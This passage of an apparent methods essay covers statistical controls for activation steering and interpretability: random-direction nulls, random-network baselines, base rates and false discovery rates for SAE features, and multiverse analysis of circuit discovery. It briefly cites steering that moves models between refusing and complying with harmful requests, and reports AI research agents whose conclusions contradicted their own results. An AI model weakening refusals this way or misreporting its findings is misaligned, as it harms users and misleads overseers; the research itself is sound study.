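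Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran into this limit in *SteerCheck* when they wanted to compare a steering direction with three kinds of random direction at a threshold of 0.01, corrected for the three comparisons. With 100 draws of each kind, the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they drew 320 of each.

Their real direction, made with CAA, steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. On 128 test items, it widened the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers by an average of 4.23. None of the 320 fully random directions matched that, which gives p = 1/321, or about 0.003 before correction. But 5% of the random directions produced an effect above 2.35, more than half the real direction's effect.

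### Why one random direction is too few

With a single random direction, the formula can't give a p-value below 0.5, because a favoured direction that was no better than random would still beat it half the time. Comparing the two directions over hundreds of prompts can give a far smaller p-value, but that test shows only that these two directions differ, as almost any two would. To find out how unusual the favoured direction is, the researcher has to draw more random directions. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their one random direction is a limited control.

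*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows how testing more random directions can tighten an estimate. The paper examines strings of bracketed codes, such as "(CCL)", that appeared when researchers steered a model strongly away from certain SAE features. With five random directions, none of the 240 outputs was flagged. With fifty, six of 2,400 were flagged, and the upper confidence limit on the rate fell from 1.6% to 0.54%.

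Those limits are based on the number of outputs, but outputs from the same direction tend to be similar, so the number of directions matters too. If one direction in ten reliably produced the codes, a random draw of five directions would include none of those directions 59% of the time, and a draw of 50 would include none 0.5% of the time.

### Random directions need the same search

The p-value is valid only if the researcher treats the favoured and random directions alike. Suppose the favoured feature is no better than a random direction, but the researcher tries it at all 54 combinations of layer and coefficient from *SteeringSafety* and keeps the best result. They then try 99 random directions at one setting each. If all 153 results are independent draws from the same distribution, the favoured feature has a 35% chance (54/153) of producing the highest result, in which case the researcher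 will report p = 0.01. The p-value will be 0.05 or lower 89% of the time.

To make the comparison fair, the researcher can give each random direction the same 54 tries and compare its best result with the feature's best result. If they also chose the feature by searching through 1,000, each null draw must be the best of 1,000 random directions. A null distribution of 99 draws then takes 99 times as much computation as the original search.

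It takes less work to fix the feature and its settings first, then run the comparison on new prompts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) froze the layer and coefficient of each CAA direction before comparing it with random directions of equal length and two other kinds of control. The real directions did substantially better across four models and seven behaviours. Freezing the settings doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the researcher chose the layer and coefficient to suit the real direction, and a random direction might have done better with different settings.

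Tuning can greatly change the effect of a random direction. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary steering, which uses a fixed coefficient, with a method that calculates a new coefficient from the activations at every token and layer. They trained the rule for calculating it on a handful of examples of the desired behaviour. The table gives average accuracy over 11 steering tasks in Llama-3.1-8B.

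| Coefficient | Real directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 73.8% | 24.7% |
| Learned, varies with context | 83.6% | 63.1% |

With a fixed coefficient, the choice of direction seems to account for most of the success. Learned coefficients closed more than half of the gap between random and real directions, and the random directions were competitive on six of the 11 tasks. Learning coefficients allows far more freedom than an ordinary grid search, since in this model it fits 4,097 numbers at each of 32 layers. Still, a researcher who had tuned only the real directions this way would have credited them with much of the success that came from tuning.

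### When random directions do little

In other experiments, random controls have had almost no effect. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotated activations within a two-dimensional plane instead of adding a direction to them. Rotating within a plane built from directions associated with refusal could move models between refusing harmful requests and complying. A random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

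In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B towards explaining things by analogy. The analogy direction raised a judge's combined score for analogy, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5. Random vectors of the same length left the score at about 3.22 across the same range of coefficients.

The behaviour being measured may explain some of the contrast with the story experiment. A model either refuses a request or doesn't, and an arbitrary push may rarely be enough to change that, whereas the mix of events in a story can change for many reasons. The studies also differ in the layer and the strength of the push. Because the size of a random push's effect is so hard to predict, researchers have to measure it in their own setup.

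### What a random direction leaves out

Directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers amplify some and are largely unaffected by others. Luo and colleagues therefore matched their directions by effect instead of length, adjusting each coefficient until steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured this change with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

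Another problem is that nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the favoured one, and it may also point away from the directions in which the model's activations normally vary. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between a random direction with d entries and any fixed direction averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B.

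Luo and colleagues therefore added two stricter controls. The first used random directions from the space spanned by the eight main axes along which the activations vary. The second rebuilt the CAA direction from the same data with scrambled labels, by randomly flipping the sign of each example pair's activation difference before averaging.

| Kind of random direction | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the real effect of 4.23 | Corrected p-value |
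|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Within the eight main axes | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Same construction, random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The real direction passed the first two comparisons and failed the third at the planned threshold of 0.01. The failure is hard to interpret because scrambling the signs often left much of the original direction intact. A quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and all four that beat it were above 0.8. Luo and colleagues still count the result as negative but warn that this control can't cleanly separate the real direction from its alternatives.

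A direction can also outperform random ones without representing the concept it is labelled with. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), CAA directions outperformed random directions of equal length by 4.94 standardised units when the answers kept their original encoding. When the researchers reversed the encoding, the average advantage was zero. Both figures were stable across five random draws. A direction that represented the concept should have kept its effect after the reversal, so these directions probably depended heavily on how the answers were presented.

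### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, the neuroscientists Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They used a kind of analysis that was standard at the time and found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the task. They deliberately did not correct for the number of voxels they tested.

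*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. The researchers replaced all the learned weights in BERT, an early language model from Google, with random ones. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several combinations of layer and activation pattern in this untrained network were significant at p < 0.05, and a probe trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance.

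Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably remove the individual correlations, as the paper says, but not the probe's success. A review's words carry information about its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of that information, so a probe can recover sentiment from a network that does nothing useful with it.

The third null hypothesis addresses this by running the whole pipeline on many random networks. The p-value formula stays the same, with networks in place of directions. In one such test, researchers trained probes on every layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomised copies. Every layer of the real model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes for the location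 of named places beat the random baseline in the last layers. So the null can be rejected, but it rules out many results that would count as discoveries if compared only with guessing.

### Convincing features from untrained models

SAE features have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had another language model describe each one. They scored each description by how well that model could use it to recognise where the feature was active.

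The scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the gap was wider in small models. To check the scoring method, the researchers gave a trained model random inputs, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores fell almost to chance, so the method can detect features that have no describable meaning.

Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. But a description such as "the word *wonderful*" can be accurate for either kind, so the researcher looking for flattery features by their labels could find a plausible candidate in a model that had learned nothing about flattery.

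Random networks are less useful as a null for steering itself. A network with random weights writes gibberish however researchers steer it, so any feature that works in a trained model will outperform it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rejects random weights for a related reason. Its main statistic depends on gradients, which are orders of magnitude larger in an untrained network, so the comparison would mostly reflect "the numerics of a broken network". Researchers can use milder alternatives, such as randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at one layer or taking a partly trained copy of the model.

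### Why multiple comparisons are the easier problem

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- Estimation error, where the result depends on the particular prompts, seeds or settings, or the researcher hasn't corrected for the number of tests. The best of 5,000 useless tries belongs here.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A search for a single flattery direction would fail this way if the model used several unrelated mechanisms.
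- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations and concludes that the network computes it.

The salmon result is an estimation error, and the random BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with random networks address much of the mismatch. The paper argues that non-identifiability is the deeper problem, because neural networks contain many redundant pathways.

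Its smallest example has an input X that is either 0 or 1. The network copies X into two internal components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher ablates B to zero, the output still equals X, so A looks like the whole circuit. If they ablate A instead, B looks like the whole circuit. Both explanations reproduce the output on every input, as does the explanation that uses both components. More data or a stricter significance threshold won't help choose among the three. A preference for simpler explanations only narrows the choice to A alone or B alone.

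A different intervention can rule out the wrong explanations. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 contradicts the explanation that only A matters, so only the explanation with both components is left. But in a large model, researchers don't usually know which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Redundancy can also hide a real mechanism, because other components may compensate when researchers ablate it.

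Some claims about interventions are still testable despite this problem. The same paper accepts that the effect of a fully specified intervention on a model has one correct value, which researchers can estimate. It objects to inferring that a component with a large effect is where the mechanism is located. A p-value can support the claim that steering with a feature raises flattery by 10 points more than steering with random directions does. To show that the model represents flattery in that feature, researchers also have to rule out other features that would raise it just as much.

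## How often do interventions work on random samples, and what risk does that imply?

A test that passes only 1.1% of useless features can still produce mostly false successes if useless features greatly outnumber real ones. To judge how likely a success is to be false, a researcher therefore needs the base rate, the share of candidate interventions that really have the claimed effect. Researchers can estimate it from a random sample, but not from published examples, because they usually choose those for having worked.

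### What chosen examples leave out

Interpretability papers often build their case on a few striking examples. One good example can show that something is possible. If steering with a feature reliably makes a model talk about coffee, for instance, then such a feature exists. But the example doesn't show how many other features the researcher tried. Critics of this cherry-picking also argue that rewarding striking examples favours methods that do well in the best case over methods that do well on average. Researchers can also choose a task or behaviour for which the method happens to work.

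Some researchers openly report looking for the best case. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested whether steering was possible at all, so its researchers searched repeatedly for steerable features and ended up with 67. This was a reasonable way to answer their question, but the success rate among those 67 features is weak evidence of how often steering would work on the rest of the SAE.

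In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". The estimate is informal, and they don't describe the prompts as a random sample. Still, it gives readers a reason not to infer from the case studies that the method usually works.

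Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) criticise papers on SAE features for showing the most interpretable features without making clear what proportion are less interpretable. Their paper, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, re-examines Anthropic's earlier claims about feature steering on public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and reports both successes and failures. Steering with one coffee feature changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", and steering against it made the model avoid the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A tennis feature made the model name soccer as its favourite sport at a coefficient of 1 and tennis at 2. A feature labelled as being about pigeons made it give the American robin as an example of a bird.

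These failures disprove any claim that a feature's label always predicts what steering with that feature will do. The failures don't show how often the prediction is wrong, because Ronge and colleagues also chose their examples by hand. They report no overall success rate and say they lacked the resources to be "properly representative". Estimating a base rate would take a different kind of study. They argue, fairly, that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use steering in safety-critical settings.

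### Estimating a rate from a random sample

Suppose a researcher draws n features at random and x of them work. The estimated success rate is p̂ = x/n, and a simple 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

If 10 features out of 100 work, the interval runs from about 4% to 16%. If 100 out of 1,000 work, it runs from about 8% to 12%. The width depends on how many features the researcher draws and hardly at all on how many the SAE contains, so a researcher can estimate the success rate for a dictionary of 32,768 features fairly well from a few hundred draws.

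An interval also makes small samples easier to compare. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found bracketed codes in 7 of 72 outputs when the researchers steered with three features together. The 95% interval is wide (4.8% to 18.7%), but its lower limit is well above 0.54%, the upper limit for random directions.

The simple formula fails when x is zero, because it gives an interval of zero width. The researcher can instead ask how high the true rate p could be without making the result surprising. The chance of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

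p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a feature works on all n random prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 successes in 100 prompts, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The limit is about 14% with 20 prompts and 45% with five. The approximation is too crude for a sample of five, so the researcher needs the exact formula.

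The rule also gives an upper bound on how common successes are. If none of 300 random features makes a model more flattering, the base rate could still be 1%, or about 330 features in an SAE of 32,768. At a base rate of 0.1%, a researcher would need to draw about 3,000 features for a 95% chance of including at least one that works.

Both calculations require random sampling. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* also screened its 50 top-ranked features and found no further case in which steering switched the model to a different but coherent voice. Because those 50 were not a random sample, the result does not put a 6% limit on how common the effect is among all features. The screen could also have missed real cases, because the model's text had already begun to degenerate at the strengths that changed its voice.

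### Features, prompts and printed outputs

A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it was drawn from. In a steering experiment, the researcher can randomly sample the SAE's features, the prompts users might write, and the steered model's outputs.

Researchers can estimate what share of an SAE's features work by sampling features at random, and how often a given feature works by sampling prompts at random. Testing one hand-picked feature on 1,000 random prompts gives a precise estimate of that feature's success rate, but no information about the other features. Testing 1,000 random features on a single prompt shows how often features affect that prompt, which may be unusually easy to influence.

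Random outputs show readers what a typical steered answer looks like. Suppose steering produces flattery in 100 of 500 answers. A researcher could easily find five flattering ones to print. If the researcher instead picks five at random, on average one will be flattering, and all five will be only about once in 3,000 draws. Printing random outputs requires no extra model runs. But five outputs are too few to estimate a rate, so the paper also needs to report the count from all 500.

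### How many features steer towards a concept

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested 12,000 of the 49,152 features in an SAE for layer 11 of the vision transformer in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They set each feature to a very high value while CLIP processed images, then measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted across a vocabulary of 5,000 concepts.

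Joseph and colleagues score each feature by S, the sum of the squared changes in probability. If a feature moves all the probability evenly onto n concepts, S is about 1/n. They counted a feature as steerable if S was above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten concepts sharing the probability equally. Of the 12,000 features, 1,322 (11.0%) met this threshold, and about 100 moved all the probability onto a single concept. Joseph and colleagues call the 12,000 features a subset and a sample but don't say they drew them at random. If they did, the 95% interval would be 10.5% to 11.6%.

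S measures how concentrated the shift is, so a feature can score well without steering towards the concept in its label. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature could promote two unrelated concepts, such as "carrot" and "organization", and still score highly. So 11% of features have a focused effect, but the share that do what their labels suggest may be lower.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested steering with randomly drawn features from two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia-70M. One was a standard SAE, and the other had an extra penalty on large weights, which left only 1,699 of its 16,384 features working. Jedryszek and Crook drew 300 working features from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and steered with each described feature on three prompts. Another language model rated whether steering had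 moved the output towards the described concept on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no difference and 4 or 5 counted as a success.

| SAE | Features with a valid description | Feature–prompt pairs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 300 of 300 | 900 | 57 (6.3%) |
| With weight penalty | 185 of 300 | 555 | 72 (13.0%) |

The percentages are shares of feature–prompt pairs. The standard SAE's 57 successes could have come from anywhere between 19 features that worked on all three prompts and 57 that worked on one each, or 6.3% to 19% of the 300 features. The interval around 6.3% would be 4.9% to 8.1% if the 900 pairs were independent, and 4.1% to 9.7% if the three results for each feature always agreed.

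The improvement from the weight penalty also depends on which features are counted. Jedryszek and Crook say it applies only to features with a valid description, and 115 of the 300 in the second SAE had none. If those 115 counted as failures on all three prompts, the rate would be 72 out of 900, or 8.0%. The difference from 6.3% could then easily arise by chance.

These rates may understate what the features can do, since Jedryszek and Crook steered with all of them at the same coefficient, and a feature that needed a higher one would have failed. In the standard SAE, the correlation between a description's quality score and steering success was only 0.06, so choosing well-described features for a demonstration would have raised the success rate very little.

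### Why preselected features do much better

Success rates are far higher when researchers filter the features first. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied features for refusing harmful requests. They kept the 300 features from each SAE with the largest difference in activity between safety-related prompts and neutral text, then discarded any whose direction barely changed the model's output. They steered with the rest at up to eight strengths and counted a feature as steerable if any strength raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 prompts.

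| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Features tested | Steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 75 | 73 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 100 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 300 | 300 |

The success rate across all features could still be low, because Khan and colleagues tested fewer than 1% of the features in each SAE. The filter may have found most of the features that affect refusal, or many others may raise it too. Their controls did not include random directions, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

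A random sample of features would help show how often interventions work, and it can also show whether a filter is useful. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) filtered features by their effect on the output and compared them with random sets of the same size. The filtered sets steered better, so the filter accounted for some of the success.

### Prompts on which steering backfires

Even a direction that works on average can fail on many individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with CAA, which derives a direction from pairs of contrasting answers. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. For each set, they built a direction from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

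On average, steering raised the model's raw score for the answer that matched the behaviour relative to its score for the answer that didn't. But on about a third of the test questions it had the opposite effect, making the desired answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. A direction with no consistent connection to a behaviour would also push about half the questions each way, so at 50% the steering was no more reliable than chance.

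Braun and colleagues read the scores directly instead of sampling text, so randomness in the model's wording can't explain these reversals. But a shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the model's answer, and they tested only one model, with multiple-choice questions. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the 250 training pairs all pointed in similar directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour.

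*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at ordinary steering strengths. Much stronger steering almost always produced a shift, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. A researcher who reported only the shift in scores would have counted those answers as successes.

If a third of prompts respond to an intervention the wrong way, five prompts chosen at random will all respond the right way about 13% of the time, but a researcher who picks the examples can always find five that do.

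Results also depend on which behaviours are tested. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and had a judge score how strongly the answers showed each one, from 0 to 100. The average score was 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for misaligned behaviours such as deception, 67.1 for characters such as pirates and 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie. Telling the model to play the part instead gave 87.9 for personality traits and 89.1 for public figures. Researchers who tested only personality traits could therefore conclude that steering works slightly better than prompting, while those who tested only public figures would find it much worse. Bas and Novak chose the 50 behaviours to cover a range of types, so their overall average isn't an estimate for behaviours in general.

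### Turning a base rate into a risk

Let π be the base rate, a the chance that a useless feature passes the test, and power the chance that a real one passes. Out of N candidates, the researcher should expect N × π × power true successes and N × (1 − π) × a false ones. The share of successes that are false is therefore

FDR = a(1 − π) / [a(1 − π) + power × π]

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. The formula approximates it by dividing one expected count by another, and the approximation is close when there are many successes.

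In the flattery test, a feature passes if it produces at least six flattering answers out of 20, so a is 0.011. Suppose the power is 0.8 and 1% of 10,000 candidate features really increase flattery. Then 80 of the 100 real features pass, along with about 109 of the 9,900 useless ones. More than half of the 189 successes are therefore false, even though the test rejects nearly 99% of useless features.

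| Base rate | False share of successes, power 0.8 | False share of successes, power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 58% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 98% |

With only 20 prompts, the feature has to raise the flattery rate from 10% to about 37% for the test to have a power of 0.8. If the feature only doubles the rate to 20%, the power is about 0.2, and the right-hand column applies. With a base rate of 0.1% and a power of 0.8, reducing the false share to 10% requires a test that passes only about one in 11,000 useless features.

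A measured success rate is not itself a base rate, because it includes false successes and leaves out real features that failed the test. If h is the share of random features that pass, then

π = (h − a) / (power − a)

For Jedryszek and Crook's standard SAE, h is 6.3% if each feature–prompt pair counts as a candidate. If the judge passes 1.1% of useless cases (a = 1.1%) and 80% of real ones, the base rate is 6.6%, and about 16% of the 57 successes are false. If a is 5% instead, the base rate falls to 1.8% and the false share rises to 78%. The researcher can estimate a by having the same judge score outputs steered with random directions, so that control is as important as the random sample of features.

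### Which base rate fits the claim

Two claims about the same SAE can have very different base rates. One is that steering with a feature moves the output towards that feature's own concept. The researcher tests this claim by trying the coffee feature on coffee and the tennis feature on tennis, so every feature could count as a success. The closest available guide to this claim's base rate is the 6% to 13% range from the language-model and CLIP studies.

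The other claim is that a feature changes one behaviour the researcher chose beforehand, such as flattery. The coffee and tennis features may steer well towards their own concepts, but they now count as failures, so the base rate should usually be much lower. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this rate from a random sample of features, but some counts give a rough idea of its size.

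Ronge and colleagues found just over 150 features with descriptions mentioning coffee across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. That is roughly 0.015% of the approximately one million features in the SAEs for those layers, and some of them may not steer the model. If only those features could make the model talk about coffee, and a researcher tested every feature with the flattery threshold, about 99% of the successes would be false. The base rate for flattery could be higher, because features with other descriptions might also work and flattery is a broader idea than coffee.

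The base rate is probably higher for refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, 88 features increased refusal, which is 0.5% of that SAE even if none of the untested features would have worked. At that base rate and a power of 0.8, about 73% of apparent successes would be false positives.

Some behaviours are so easy to disrupt that interventions often succeed for the wrong reason. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature brought refusal rates close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. The paper attributes this to indiscriminate disruption of the model. Each such drop is a false success for the claim that a feature specifically controls refusal, so *a* can be far above 0.011. If half of all random features reduced refusal enough to pass, about 83% of successes would be false, even with a base rate of 11% and a power of 0.8. A claim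 that a feature increases refusal is less prone to this problem, because disrupting the model doesn't seem to make it refuse more.

The relevant base rate is the one among the candidates the researcher actually tested. If labels carry some information about steering, searching only features with labels related to praise should raise that rate. A good shortlist can therefore make each success more likely to be real, as well as reduce the number of tries. To find out how much a shortlist helps, the researcher can test a random sample from it and another from the rest of the SAE.

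### When the paper reports only the best result

The FDR formula describes all the features that pass the threshold, but a paper often reports only the best one. If real features have large effects, the best result is more likely to be real than a typical success. In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests 1,000 features, each at one coefficient on 20 prompts. Useless features leave flattery at 10%, while real ones raise it to either 37% or 20%. The last column assumes the researcher breaks ties at random.

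| Real features among 1,000 | Flattery rate with a real feature | False share of all successes | Approximate chance that the best result is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 20% | 84% | 65% |
| 1 | 37% | 93% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 98% | 95% |

With ten strong features, at least one will usually produce ten or more flattering answers, which a useless feature almost never does. So the best result is nearly always real, although most of the other successes are false positives. With weaker or rarer features, the best result can easily be due to luck.

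This calculation assumes that all useless features are equally noisy. If some directions disrupt the model much more than others, they are more likely to produce extreme scores, so choosing the best result will favour them. The best result could then be less trustworthy than a typical success.

If the SAE contains no feature that controls the chosen behaviour, even the best result is false. If a quarter of researchers searched for such behaviours and everyone published their best result, at least a quarter of the published results would be false, however strong the real features were in the other searches.

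Searches of this kind may be common. Joseph and colleagues steered with about a quarter of the SAE features at layer 11 of CLIP and could reach only about 550 of the 5,000 concepts in their vocabulary. By that measure, a researcher who searched the same features for one of the other 4,450 concepts would have had nothing real to find. The full SAE would probably reach more concepts.

### Has anyone measured the rate in published work?

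No one appears to have measured the false discovery rate for published interpretability interventions. Applying the formula to the whole literature would require a typical base rate, threshold and power, and papers seldom report enough about their searches to estimate these. The percentages in the tables therefore depend on the stated assumptions.

Two recent projects check interpretability research in other ways. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluated research by a group of AI agents and found that, on average, their reports failed 27.3% of checks for consistency with their results. The failure rate among human researchers may be very different. In one case, an agent concluded that the evidence strongly supported a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. *Mechanist* (2026) tested whether an AI system could reproduce claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. A failure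 could be due to the original claim or to the AI system. Even if the 16 papers had been a random sample and every claim had held up, the exact version of the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 17%.

Researchers could measure how often published intervention claims fail by taking a random sample of them and repeating each experiment on new prompts. Each repeat would need random directions as a control and enough data to detect an effect of a plausible size. If about 30% of the claims failed, researchers would need a sample of roughly 80 to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points.

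## How far does the conclusion move between defensible analyses?

Repeating a steering experiment on new prompts can show whether the first result was due to chance. But the repeat keeps the original layer, coefficient and judge, and another competent researcher might have chosen differently and reached another conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

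### What a multiverse analysis measures

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of analysis choices, each called a specification, and report all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed the method for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They point out that different ways of processing raw data produce different datasets, each of which can give a different result. Many researchers now also vary the statistical model. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) note that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory.

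Gelman and Loken write a test statistic as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices. A significance test fixes φ and considers how the result would vary with new data. A multiverse analysis fixes y and varies φ, so it measures how much the conclusion depends on the researcher's choices. It doesn't rule out a chance result, because all the specifications may rely on the same unrepresentative prompts.

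A multiverse analysis normally gives no p-value across specifications, because the researcher chose the specifications rather than drawing them at random. If six of ten analyses support a claim and the researcher adds four near copies of one of those six, support rises from 60% to 71% without any new evidence. Steegen and colleagues say the method produces no single summary value and no threshold for calling an effect robust. *IPMAN* (2026) points out that they also suggest ways to produce a summary, such as averaging the p-values.

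Some related methods include tests. Specification curve analysis tests the median effect across specifications, as *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) gives each specification a p-value adjusted for the number tried, so a researcher can choose one after trying them all. Both test whether an effect is zero, but interventions nearly always change something, so a researcher usually needs to know whether the conclusion stays the same across specifications.

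### One task, 15,840 specifications

Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) applied the method to circuit discovery. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two analysts who used the same tool with different reasonable settings would file compatible descriptions.

The test case was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Mahale treats the model as a graph with 32,491 edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component. The discovery methods estimate how much ablating each edge would change the model's output, then keep the edges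 with the largest effects as the circuit.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score the edges | 7 |
| Way of ablating an edge | 7 |
| Way of corrupting the prompt | 4, for the five ablation methods that need a corrupted prompt |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

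These options give 18,480 specifications, and every option came from a published implementation. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and the pass criteria before the main run, and drafted two abstracts so that neither outcome could look like a surprise. Every run with one of the seven objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold rule in 8,279 of them (52.3%), and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

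A fixed program, with no language model involved, turned each circuit into a claim about where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of specifications, n_c is the number that produced claim c, and the sum runs over all claims. F was 73.2%, with a 95% interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. The specifications produced nine different claims, and the highest possible F with nine claims is about 89%. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1% of specifications), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%).

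The circuits themselves had little in common. Mahale measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap between pairs was 4%, compared with about 0.3% expected for two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size.

These figures exclude specifications that failed to produce a circuit. Only 0.3% of specifications using the comprehensiveness metric failed, but 78% of those using sufficiency did, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the 25% in the original design. Mahale disclosed this imbalance before finalizing the plan, but the 73.2% figure still gives comprehensiveness about twice its intended weight.

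### Where the disagreement comes from

Standardising the metric would lower the disagreement rate to 59.4%, more than standardising any other single choice. Standardising any of the other six leaves the rate above 70%, and fixing the seed lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. Lan and colleagues similarly warn that switching metrics can reverse the ranking of a model's most important components.

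Circuit size matters even more than the metric. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.5%. When the claim also omitted size and named only the layers, disagreement was 27.1%, still above the preregistered limit of 20%.

The threshold rule selected circuits ranging from 10 edges to 10,000, or nearly a third of the model. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same claim, which must be the most common one, since circuits that large can't count as sparse. Much of the conflict between early and late layers is therefore between very large circuits and very small ones. Many researchers wouldn't publish a third of a model as a circuit, and for them the 73.2% figure overstates the problem.

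But the 27.5% is an average over very different cases. The table compares disagreement among discovered circuits with disagreement among random circuits of the same size.

| Edges | Specifications | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
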